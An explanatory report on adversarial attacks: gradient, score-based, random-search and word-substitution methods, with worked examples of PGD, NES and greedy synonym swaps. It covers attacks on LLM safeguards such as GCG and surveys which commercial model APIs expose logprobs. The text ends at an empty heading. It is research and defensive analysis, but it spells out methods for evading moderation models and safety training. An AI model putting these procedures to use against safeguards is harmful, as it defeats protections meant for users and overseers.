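# Adversarial attacks that need a model's output probabilities: their limits, and the value of input cleaning, varied training data and larger models as defences

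## What does an attacker need to see to mislead a model?

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. The standard case is a photograph with a faint pattern added. A person still recognises the object, but an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes) returns the wrong class. Researchers had demonstrated the effect on spam filters by 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to produce such inputs for neural networks, according to the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute, NIST (2025).

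That method used the model's own derivatives, which can't be computed without the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its outputs. Most people who might attack a commercial system don't have the weights. They can send an input and read the output, which may be a full list of probabilities, a single word or a paragraph of text. The provider chooses which of these to return, so withholding the probabilities looks like an easy defence.

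### What counts as an adversarial input

Write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its correct label and $C(x)$ for the class that the model returns. The attacker looks for an altered input $x' = x + \delta$ that meets two conditions:

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad C(x') \ne y.$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the limit on how far the altered input may lie from the original. The subscript $p$ sets the distance measure, which is the largest change to any single number when $p = \infty$ and ordinary straight-line distance when $p = 2$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a budget of 8/255 with $p = \infty$ lets the attacker change each of them by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

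An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong class, $C(x') \ne y$. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) defines a targeted attack as one in which the attacker picks a class $y^*$ in advance and needs $C(x') = y^*$. Targeted attacks are harder. Which kind matters depends on the application. For example, someone hiding malware from a detector needs it to be labelled "benign", and gains nothing from having a benign file labelled as malware.

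The budget limits how much an attacker can change an input, which excludes trivial attacks. Without it, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog and claim success when the model answers "dog". The budget is a crude measure of whether two inputs look the same to a person, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that it matches real threats poorly. They still defend it because a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, although withstanding small perturbations doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand a realistic attacker.

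The budget is much harder to define for text. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, but there is no word a hundredth of the way from "film" to "movie". An attacker can change characters, swap words or rephrase whole sentences, and the number of edits is a poor guide to whether the meaning survived. For example, *Adversarial natural language processing* (Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, 2025) presents replacing "excellent" with "terrible" in a product review as a word-level attack that preserves the overall meaning. But this one-word edit does change the meaning, so a sentiment classifier that changes its label in response is working correctly.

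The definition fits large language models even less well. When an attacker wants a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, there is often no original input to stay close to, because the model should not produce that output for any input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that researchers therefore almost always leave the attacker's choice of text unbounded. This removes $\epsilon$, the common measure for comparing attacks.

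### From logits to a label

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit, which can take any size and either sign. A function named softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The exponential makes every term positive and the division makes the terms add up to one. The label is the class with the largest $p_i$. Take a classifier with three classes and follow one photograph of a cat through two successive alterations (the figures are invented):

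| Input | Logits: cat, dog, fox | Probabilities: cat, dog, fox | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.98, 0.015, 0.005 | cat |
| After a small alteration | 2.0, 1.6, 0.1 | 0.55, 0.37, 0.08 | cat |
| After a further alteration | 1.6, 1.9, 0.1 | 0.39, 0.52, 0.09 | dog |

An attacker who receives the probabilities can see from the second row that the alteration lowered "cat" by 0.43 and that most of this went to "dog". Another change in the same direction will probably change the label. An attacker who receives only the label gets "cat" for both rows, and can't tell whether the alteration helped, did nothing or made things worse. With three classes, the label can stay "cat" until its probability falls to just above one third, and the attacker gets the same reply over that whole range. Garcia, Chen and colleagues, in *Less is More*, describe the label as a step function for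 this reason. It is flat everywhere except where the label changes, so it doesn't show the attacker which direction to alter the input.

Withholding the logits but returning probabilities, however, gives almost no protection. The logarithm of a softmax probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class. Vakanski (2024), in *Evasion Attacks against Black-box Machine Learning Models*, notes that this constant cancels when an attacker compares two classes. In the first row, $\ln(0.98/0.015)$ is about 4.2, which is the difference between the logits 5.2 and 1.0.

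A high probability does not mean that an answer can be trusted. Vakanski reproduces a case in which an attack changed a commercial content-moderation model's label for an image from "drug" with confidence 0.99 to "safe" with confidence 0.96.

A language model runs the same computation once for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Its classes are the entries in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and the softmax gives each one a probability of coming next. A logprob is the natural logarithm of that probability, so 0.98 becomes −0.02 and 0.55 becomes −0.60. Adding the logprobs of successive tokens gives the logprob of the whole string. If a prompt asks for a one-word verdict, "positive" or "negative", the logprobs of those two words can serve as a classifier's scores.

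Output probabilities match an attacker's goal less closely when the model writes a free-form reply, because no single token shows that the safeguard failed. Attackers instead use a proxy they can measure, such as the probability that the reply opens with words of agreement. Rando and colleagues describe this proxy as a workaround.

### Levels of access

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker has no access to the model's internals. It sorts them partly by whether the attacker may query the target and how much each reply contains. The order below adds access to the weights at the top and language models near the bottom, and uses the second row of the cat example as the query.

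| What the attacker has | What one query yields | Name of the attack or the access |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Everything, including the exact direction in which to alter the input | Gradient-based, or white-box |
| All probabilities | cat 0.55, dog 0.37, fox 0.08 | Score-based |
| The top few probabilities (here one) | cat 0.55 | Partial-information, or top-k |
| The label | cat | Label-only, hard-label or decision-based |
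| A text reply | A sentence that mentions a cat | Text-only |
| No queries | Nothing | Transfer from another model |

The common term "black-box" covers every row except the top one, so it blurs exactly the differences that matter here.

A text reply is less useful to an attacker than a label because the attacker must first interpret it, but it can still leak information about the model's probabilities. Many services pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, so someone who sends the same prompt repeatedly can estimate a word's probability by counting how often it comes back. Telling a probability of 0.55 from one of 0.50 with reasonable confidence takes about 400 repeats.

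An attacker who cannot query the target can still prepare inputs on a surrogate, a model under their own control, and hope that the inputs also work on the target. Suya and colleagues give the example of malware that must pass a victim's detector when its author cannot test it there first. Attackers also use cruder methods. NIST reports an analysis of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The analysts found 100 adversarial examples among them, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images without any optimisation.

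In principle, more information can never hurt an attacker, since anyone who sees the probabilities can ignore them and use the label. In practice, Suya and colleagues built the strongest attack then known for services that return the top few probabilities, and it still did worse than existing attacks that use the label alone. This is most likely because researchers had worked much harder on label-only attacks. It is also a reason not to judge a defence's strength by the best attack published against it.

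### Measuring success

The query budget is the number of requests the attacker may send to the target. The provider may limit requests, or the attacker may send fewer to save money or avoid notice. A success rate reported without a query budget is therefore weak evidence of how an attack would perform against a deployed system. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) used budgets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 queries in its evaluation.

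Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong, counting only inputs it got right before the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly under attack. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 720 of those 900 without correcting any of the other 100. The attack success rate is 720/900, or 80%, and the robust accuracy is 180/1,000, or 18%.

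Papers define attack success rate differently. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) counts every input whose predicted class changes, whether or not the original prediction was right. If the same attack also moved 50 of the 100 misclassified images from one wrong class to another, its formula would give 77%. This rate equals one minus the robust accuracy only for a model that makes no mistakes on clean inputs.

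Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model stays correct under every perturbation within the budget. Djilani and colleagues note that computing this exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of inputs the model still gets right. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might find errors that the first one missed. A reported robust accuracy of 60% therefore means that the true value is 60% or less, and how much less depends on the strength of the attack.

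Whether an attack on a language model has succeeded is a matter of judgement. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether a reply was harmful, and Rando and colleagues warn that many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it's useless. An 80% success rate against a chatbot is therefore not directly comparable to the same rate against an image classifier.

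Because of the upper-bound problem, researchers insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues regard an evaluation without one as fundamentally flawed. Their typical example is a defence that distorts the model's gradients. Standard gradient-based attacks then fail and the defence looks strong, but the misleading inputs still exist, and an attacker can find them by estimating the gradients from queries. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), adaptive attacks have bypassed more than 50 defences published at leading machine-learning venues. The paper also expresses doubt that outsiders will test language-model defences as thoroughly, because of the computing power required. If so, an unbroken language-model defence deserves less credit than an image defence with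 the same record.

Carlini and colleagues also adopt a rule from cryptography, that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works and keep secret only what is easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. Output probabilities fit this rule badly, because a provider can't replace them without changing the model, and it takes experiments to find out whether a patient attacker can reconstruct them from labels.

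### Attacks on inputs and attacks on training data

The attacks described so far give a misleading input to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead inserts or modifies examples in the training data so that the model learns something wrong. NIST treats the two separately because the first requires control over the model's inputs and the second requires control over its training data. Backdoor attacks require both, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to an input to trigger the error.

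The difference matters for defence because "cleaning" can refer to inputs or to training data. Input cleaning changes or filters an input before it reaches the model. Training-data cleansing removes faulty or malicious examples before training, but a model trained on clean data can still be easy to mislead with an altered photograph. Shaw and colleagues list synonym encoding, which makes a text classifier less sensitive to particular words, alongside the removal of duplicate texts and of sensitive personal information. Of the three, only synonym encoding is aimed at adversarial inputs.

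### Two claims about defence

If recent accounts hold up, hiding a model's output probabilities makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. Attacks that depend on these probabilities, called score-based attacks, are commonly said to become impractical once a system stops returning them. Garcia and colleagues write that they need information that "would be impractical to receive in real-world systems". Early measurements gave this claim some support. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues ran targeted attacks on an image classifier and needed a median of 11,550 queries with all the probabilities, 49,624 with only the top label and its probability, and about 2.7 million with the label alone. But the label-only attack still succeeded on 90% of its images, and Garcia and colleagues also say that label-only attackers now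 perform comparably to attackers who have the full gradient. NIST reports that recent attacks without access to the model's internals typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though it doesn't separate attacks that use scores from those that use labels.

The other claim is that cleaning inputs, training on more varied data and using larger models make a system less vulnerable. Shaw and colleagues recommend input preprocessing and adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs with their correct labels to the training data. They also say that smaller versions of transformers, the family that includes today's language models, are more vulnerable to attack, but they cite no study for this.

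## How do attacks use gradients and output probabilities?

An attacker who wants a wrong answer usually judges each alteration by the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. A common version is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, $J = -\ln p_y$. In the earlier cat example, the loss rises from 0.02 to 0.60 and then to 0.94. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate which alteration will raise the loss fastest, but one with only the probabilities has to find an alteration by trial. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers made that search far more efficient.

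### Following the gradient

The gradient of the loss, written $\nabla_x J$, has one entry for every number in the image. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that pixel value rises. One backward pass through the network, a computation that developers also use in training, yields all the entries at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it for an attack that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

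$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so each pixel value moves up or down by the full $\epsilon$. A budget with $p = \infty$ lets every value move that far regardless of the others, so this is the best possible step if the loss is linear in the input. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives this version and notes that the method is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation that would work.

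The same formula helps to explain why such faint changes work. In a purely linear model, the gap between the "cat" and "dog" logits is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If $n$ values each move by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction and the weights have an average size of $m$, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If $m$ is 0.001 (an invented figure), pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ is 8/255, the sum moves by 0.031 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 4.7. That is more than the gap of 4.2 in the original photograph. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the sum by about 0.01, because most of its effects cancel out.

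Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to apply to them too. They tested the method on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong and a neural network got 89.4% wrong. The change is noticeable, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them.

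A network is only roughly linear, though, so the best direction at the original image may be a poor one a short distance away. The remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this iterated form under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

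The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. For example, suppose a pixel has a value of 100 on the scale of 0 to 255, with $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$. Four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If changes elsewhere in the image reverse the sign of the gradient for this pixel, the value comes down again, a correction the one-step method can't make. Attackers usually begin at a random point within the budget and may repeat the run from several such points.

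In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018) tested a one-step and a ten-step attack on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and had to make the classifier choose a randomly selected target class. The one-step attack succeeded on 23.5% of the images and the ten-step attack succeeded on all of them.

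Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of images to see whether another way of using gradients could do much better. The runs ended at points far apart but with nearly the same loss, which led the researchers to conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find inputs with much higher loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

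Text is harder to attack this way because an attacker can't move a word slightly in the direction of the gradient. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, give this as the reason most attacks on text had relied on rules for swapping characters or words. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for attacking the safeguards of language models, uses the gradient as a rough guide to which tokens to swap. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers, and use it to estimate how the loss would change if any other token in the vocabulary replaced a given one. The estimate is often wrong because the gradient is only reliable for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses the estimates only to make a shortlist, then runs the model on the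 candidates and picks the one that gives the wanted reply the highest output probability.

### Estimating the gradient from probabilities

Without the weights, an attacker can measure a slope by changing one pixel value a little in each direction and comparing the replies. This is the method of finite differences. If $g(x)$ is any number computed from the returned probabilities, the slope for pixel value $i$ is approximately

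$$\frac{g(x + h e_i) - g(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ changes value $i$ and nothing else. Each slope takes two queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels therefore needs 301,056 queries for one gradient, and ten steps of PGD need just over 3 million.

*ZOO* (2017), an early attack of this kind, performed about as well as the best gradient-based attack of its time. However, Bhagoji and colleagues reported that it needed about 1.5 million queries for an MNIST digit and 510,000 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

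Bhagoji and colleagues reduced the number of queries by dividing the pixel values at random into groups of eight. They shifted all eight values together and assigned the measured slope to each. An MNIST image has 784 values, which makes 98 groups, so estimating one gradient takes 196 queries at two per group. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and needs 768 queries. These counts give the paper's figure of 200 to 800 queries for a one-step attack. An iterated attack, which repeats the estimate at every step, takes about 8,000.

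Estimating the gradient for groups of pixels takes fewer queries but is less accurate. In untargeted one-step attacks, grouping lowered the success rate from 92.9% to 61.5% on MNIST and from 86.0% to 66.8% on CIFAR-10. The paper's summary gives a figure close to 90% for one-step attacks with few queries, which must refer to a variant that groups pixel values by principal component analysis and so requires data resembling the model's training set. Iteration raised the success rate with random groups to 98.4% on MNIST and 99.0% on CIFAR-10.

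These images are very small. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, estimating each gradient with groups of eight values would still take 37,632 queries, and cutting that to 200 would require groups of about 1,500 values.

The choice of $g$ also matters. When a classifier is very confident, a small change to the input barely moves its top probability. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore used the difference between the logarithms of the two highest probabilities as $g$. This equals the difference between the two logits, and they found that it worked better than the ordinary loss. An untargeted attacker using it needs only the top two probabilities from the service.

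They then tried the attack on Clarifai, a company whose online image classifiers returned a confidence score for each category. Against its model for detecting sexual content, they succeeded on 20 of 21 images (95.2%), with around 200 queries per image. For the company's content-moderation model they show one example, much like the case Vakanski reproduces. The label of a photograph of a drug and a syringe changed from "drug" to "safe" after 197 queries, though the drug was still easy to see. The researchers picked the images themselves and the sample is tiny, so the success rate is weak evidence about the service as a whole, but the attacks worked without any knowledge of the training data.

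Ilyas and colleagues, whose query counts at different levels of access appeared in the first section, stopped measuring pixels or fixed groups altogether. Their estimator comes from a family of optimisation methods called natural evolution strategies (NES):

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[P(y \mid x + \sigma u_i) - P(y \mid x - \sigma u_i)\right]u_i.$$

Each $u_i$ is a pattern of random noise that covers the whole image, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The procedure for one step is as follows:

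1. Draw a noise pattern, add it faintly to the current image and query the model. Then subtract the same pattern from the image and query again.
2. Multiply the pattern by the difference between the two probabilities. If adding the noise gives the target class 0.012 and subtracting it gives 0.009, the pattern gets a weight of +0.003. If the results are the other way round, it gets −0.003.
3. Repeat with $n$ patterns, average the weighted patterns and take a PGD step using the signs of the result.

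*Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, shows that this way of estimating the gradient amounts to finite differences along random directions. In a space with 150,528 dimensions, a few random directions are almost at right angles to one another, so the estimate captures only the part of the gradient that lies along them.

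If an attacker uses 25 patterns, each step takes 50 queries, and the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{25/150{,}528}$, or 0.013, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. This estimate is poor, but most steps still go slightly the right way, and the attacker can take about 6,000 of them with the queries needed for one full finite-difference gradient. The median of 11,550 queries for a targeted attack equals 231 such steps.

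The number of queries needed varies a great deal between images. The 2017 version reported a mean of 24,780 queries at the same success rate of 99.2%, so a minority of images probably took far more than the median. Harder goals also took more queries. When the altered images had to keep the wrong label under rotations of up to 30 degrees, the mean over ten images rose to 3.78 million queries, even with twice the perturbation budget.

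### Random search

An attacker can also skip the gradient and keep any change that helps. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) presents one such method, the Simple Black-box Attack (SimBA), with an implementation of under 20 lines. SimBA picks a direction at random from a fixed set, for example one colour value of one pixel, and adds a small step in that direction. If the probability of the correct class falls, it keeps the step. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that doesn't help either, it moves on to another direction. The first try succeeds about half the time, so each update takes between 1.4 and 1.5 queries on average.

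SimBA never uses a direction twice, and its directions are all at right angles to each other, so the straight-line distance from the original after $T$ updates is at most $\sqrt{T}$ times the step size. With the paper's step of 0.2, an attacker who must stay within a distance of 5 can make 625 updates, which takes roughly 900 queries.

Random directions often lower the probability that a model gives the correct class. Guo and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, a common image classifier. When they changed a single pixel value, raising it or lowering it (at least one of the two) reduced that probability in 73% of cases. When they added or subtracted a smooth wave pattern across the whole image, the figure was 98%. Their untargeted attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took a median of 944 queries with single pixel values and 582 with waves.

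For targeted attacks, using waves reduced the median from 7,038 to 4,854 queries but was less reliable. It failed on about 2.5% of the images even after 60,000 queries, whereas changing single pixel values eventually succeeded on every image. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still describes SimBA as a strong baseline.

SimBA is slow because it takes small steps, and it can't undo a bad one. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) makes large changes from the start. The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, that shift the colours up or down by the full $\epsilon$. It then picks a square at a random position, sets each colour channel inside it to the original value plus or minus $\epsilon$, and queries the model. The attack keeps the change only if it reduces the margin,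 which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class.

On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the first squares the attack changes measure about 50 by 50, and they shrink on a fixed schedule to about 3 by 3 by the end of a 10,000-query run. The shape matters because the first layers of these classifiers process small square patches. In a test on ResNet-50, the attack took 73 queries on average when it changed squares and 339 when it changed the same number of pixels scattered at random.

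The paper compares Square Attack with other attacks on three undefended ImageNet classifiers. The attacks were untargeted, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and a limit of 10,000 queries. SignHunter, which estimates the signs of the gradient, came closest to Square Attack in average number of queries.

| Classifier | Square Attack: average queries | Median | Failures | SignHunter: average queries | Median | Failures |
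|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 197 | 24 | 0.3% | 471 | 95 | 1.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 11 | 0.0% | 129 | 39 | 0.1% |
| VGG-16 | 31 | 1 | 0.0% | 95 | 43 | 0.3% |

The earlier NES figure of 11,550 queries isn't directly comparable, because it is for targeted attacks. Ilyas and colleagues wrote in 2018 that previous targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier required on the order of millions of queries. The pace of improvement since then had little to do with better access, since all these attackers saw the same probabilities and learned to use them with fewer queries.

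Square Attack's random search can beat PGD, even though PGD uses the model's weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations with $p = \infty$, but they measured the budget by straight-line distance. With a budget of 2.5, PGD reduced robust accuracy to 69.2% from one starting point and to 36.0% with 100 restarts. A single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. The model's gradients were misleading in this setting, which hindered PGD but not Square Attack, because Square Attack doesn't use gradients.

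This doesn't refute the conjecture about PGD, which concerns attacks that use gradients and rests on experiments with $p = \infty$. In that setting, the same model was about equally robust to both kinds of attack, with 88.13% robust accuracy under the best gradient-based attack and 88.25% under Square Attack, though Square Attack needed 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per digit.

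### Replacing words one at a time

Attacks on text classifiers also keep changes that help. TextFooler, the attack in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), and BERT-Attack both replace words in a text until the classifier's label changes. Both are greedy, meaning they make the best available change at each step and don't reconsider it. BERT-Attack gets its candidate replacements from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and Li and colleagues used it against classifiers that were also built on BERT.

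Take a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the sentence "The film was a delightful surprise". All the probabilities in this example are invented. The first query returns "positive" with probability 0.94. The attacker then removes each word in turn to see how much the classifier depends on it:

| Word removed | Probability of "positive" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.94 | 0.00 |
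| film | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| was | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| a | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| delightful | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| surprise | 0.86 | 0.08 |

"Delightful" ranks first, so the attacker restores the full sentence and tries four synonyms in its place. The probability of "positive" is 0.92 with "lovely", 0.90 with "charming", 0.83 with "enjoyable" and 0.78 with "pleasant". The label is still "positive" each time, so the attacker keeps "pleasant", which lowered the probability most, and moves on to "surprise". Replacing that word with "revelation" gives 0.73, "discovery" gives 0.66, and "shock" gives 0.41, which changes the label to "negative". A person would find "The film was a pleasant shock" a little odd but would still take it as praise.

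The attack took 14 queries: one for the original sentence, six for the ranking and seven for the replacements. In general, attacking a text of $n$ words by trying $k$ candidates for each of $m$ words takes $1 + n + km$ queries. A 200-word review with 50 candidates for each of ten words would take 701. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports success rates above 90% for an attack of this type, but notes that querying the model for each word makes it slow. Some of its replacements also aren't synonyms, as the paper notes, so part of any such success rate may come from texts whose meaning changed.

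### Coarse scores and missing scores

If the film classifier returns only a label, removing any one of the six words still gives "positive", so the attacker cannot rank the words. All four synonyms for "delightful" also give "positive", so the attacker has no reason to prefer "pleasant". The attacker can still try combinations blindly, but with four alternatives for each of the six words, there are 15,625 versions of the sentence. That number grows exponentially with sentence length, whereas the greedy attack's query count grows in proportion to it.

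The image attacks fail for the same reason when the model returns only labels. In finite differences and NES, both queries of a pair return the same label, so the estimated gradient is zero. SimBA and Square Attack find no improvement to keep. An attacker who has only labels must first construct another measure of progress, as Ilyas and colleagues did using many more queries.

Even rounding the scores can greatly weaken these attacks. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the probabilities to two decimal places and reran their attacks on undefended models, no version succeeded on more than 28.0% of the images. This is probably because their test steps were so small. In attacks on logit differences, each step changed pixel values by 0.01, which on CIFAR-10's scale of 0 to 255 is less than an ordinary image file can record. A change that small often leaves the rounded probability unchanged.

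But they kept the attack's parameters the same, so the result applies to an attacker who doesn't adapt to the rounding. Larger test steps would produce larger differences in the output probabilities. Square Attack changes whole patches by up to twice $\epsilon$, so many of its improvements would probably still be visible after rounding, except where the classifier is so confident that the probability rounds to 1.00 both before and after the change.

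Square Attack doesn't need the scores for every image. Its median of one query against VGG-16 means that, for at least half the images, the initial stripes changed the label before the attack had compared any scores. An attacker who saw only the label would have succeeded on those images just as quickly.

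## Which deployed systems return output probabilities?

As of late 2026, OpenAI's strongest language models and all of Anthropic's return no output probabilities, and Google has apparently withdrawn them from its Gemini 3 models. Some smaller and older models still return them, as do many image-labelling services.

### Language models

Whether an attacker can see output probabilities depends on how they reach the model. Chat apps show users only text. Developers who connect their own programs to the model through an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving replies, can sometimes also request log probabilities (logprobs). Attackers can open developer accounts too. But someone attacking a company's customer-service bot usually sees only the text the company passes on, even if the company receives logprobs.

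OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, lists an option that returns the log probability of each token in the reply and of up to 20 likely alternatives at each position. OpenAI says support differs between models, particularly for the newer reasoning models, which write out hidden reasoning before they answer. Developers can turn off the hidden reasoning on some of these models.

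OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists logprobs as supported on GPT-5.2 only when reasoning effort is "none", the model's default setting. Requests for logprobs at any other setting produce an error, as do all such requests to the older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. An article republished by the technology publisher O'Reilly states that OpenAI no longer provides logprobs for any GPT-5 model, which is correct for the original models but wrong for later ones with reasoning off.

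Developers' tests mostly agree with the documentation. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer reported getting logprobs from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 and from GPT-5.3 Codex. On all of these except GPT-5.1, asking for two or more alternatives per token caused a server error. Another later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. An attacker often doesn't need the alternatives. If a model must answer "positive" or "negative" and gives "positive" a probability of 0.94, "negative" can have at most 0.06.

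The same rule applies to the GPT-6 models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs from their requests unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so they return no logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, which implies that they can return logprobs, though OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly. Those logprobs would describe the model with reasoning off, and an input that misleads it in that mode may not mislead it when reasoning is on.

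Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's API call Claude models. It lists the request for logprobs as "Ignored" and the matching field in the reply as "Always empty". O'Reilly's article says Anthropic has never provided logprobs. Repeatedly sampling Claude's replies is also slower, because each request through this layer returns one reply, while OpenAI's reference allows up to 128. Telling a probability of 0.55 from 0.50 takes about 400 repeats, which would require about 400 requests to Claude but only four to an OpenAI model that supports the maximum.

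Google has changed its policy several times. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a forum thread from the time of Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, one developer hit a daily limit on requests with logprobs after three calls. That limit would stop an attack that needs hundreds of such requests, unless the attacker had many accounts. Google became less cautious in July 2025, at least for a while, when Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, would return the logprob of the chosen token and of up to 20 alternatives.

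Developers then reported in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that Google's simpler Gemini API had stopped returning logprobs for Gemini 2.5 Flash overnight, without an announcement. Vertex AI still returned them for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, Vertex AI later stopped returning them for the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. One developer in that thread also lost them on Gemini 2.5.

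In August 2026, a user named J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither model returned logprobs by either route, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Someone replied that this was working as intended and that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs. It isn't clear whether that person works for Google, but the report is probably correct, because Google's servers returned the error "Logprobs is not supported for this model" for the Gemini 3 previews.

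The evidence on other providers is thinner. Amux, a company that resells access to models, says xAI's Grok models accept requests for logprobs but never return them. Apidog's *DeepSeek API*, a copy of the Chinese developer's documentation from 2025, lists logprobs as unsupported on DeepSeek's reasoning model.

| Models | Logprobs available to a developer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | OpenAI's guide |
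| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Probably, with reasoning off | Implied by OpenAI's guide |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Yes, with reasoning off | OpenAI's guide and developers' tests |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | None | OpenAI's guide |
| Claude, all models | None | Anthropic's compatibility page and O'Reilly |
| Gemini 3 generation | None | Forum reports and an error message |
| Gemini 2.5 | Yes on Vertex AI, with interruptions | Google's 2025 announcement and forum reports |
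| Grok | None | Amux, a third party |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model, 2025 | None | Apidog's copy of the documentation |

If a provider's reference pages list a field for log probabilities, that is only weak evidence that a given model returns them. Google Cloud documented such fields in June 2025, but the Gemini 3 models don't return log probabilities, so the only sure way to check a model is to send it a request.

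None of this applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Whoever runs one can read every probability and compute gradients. DeepSeek's API did not return logprobs for R1, its reasoning model in early 2025, but an attacker with enough hardware could get them by running the weights DeepSeek had published.

### Image labelling, moderation, spam and malware

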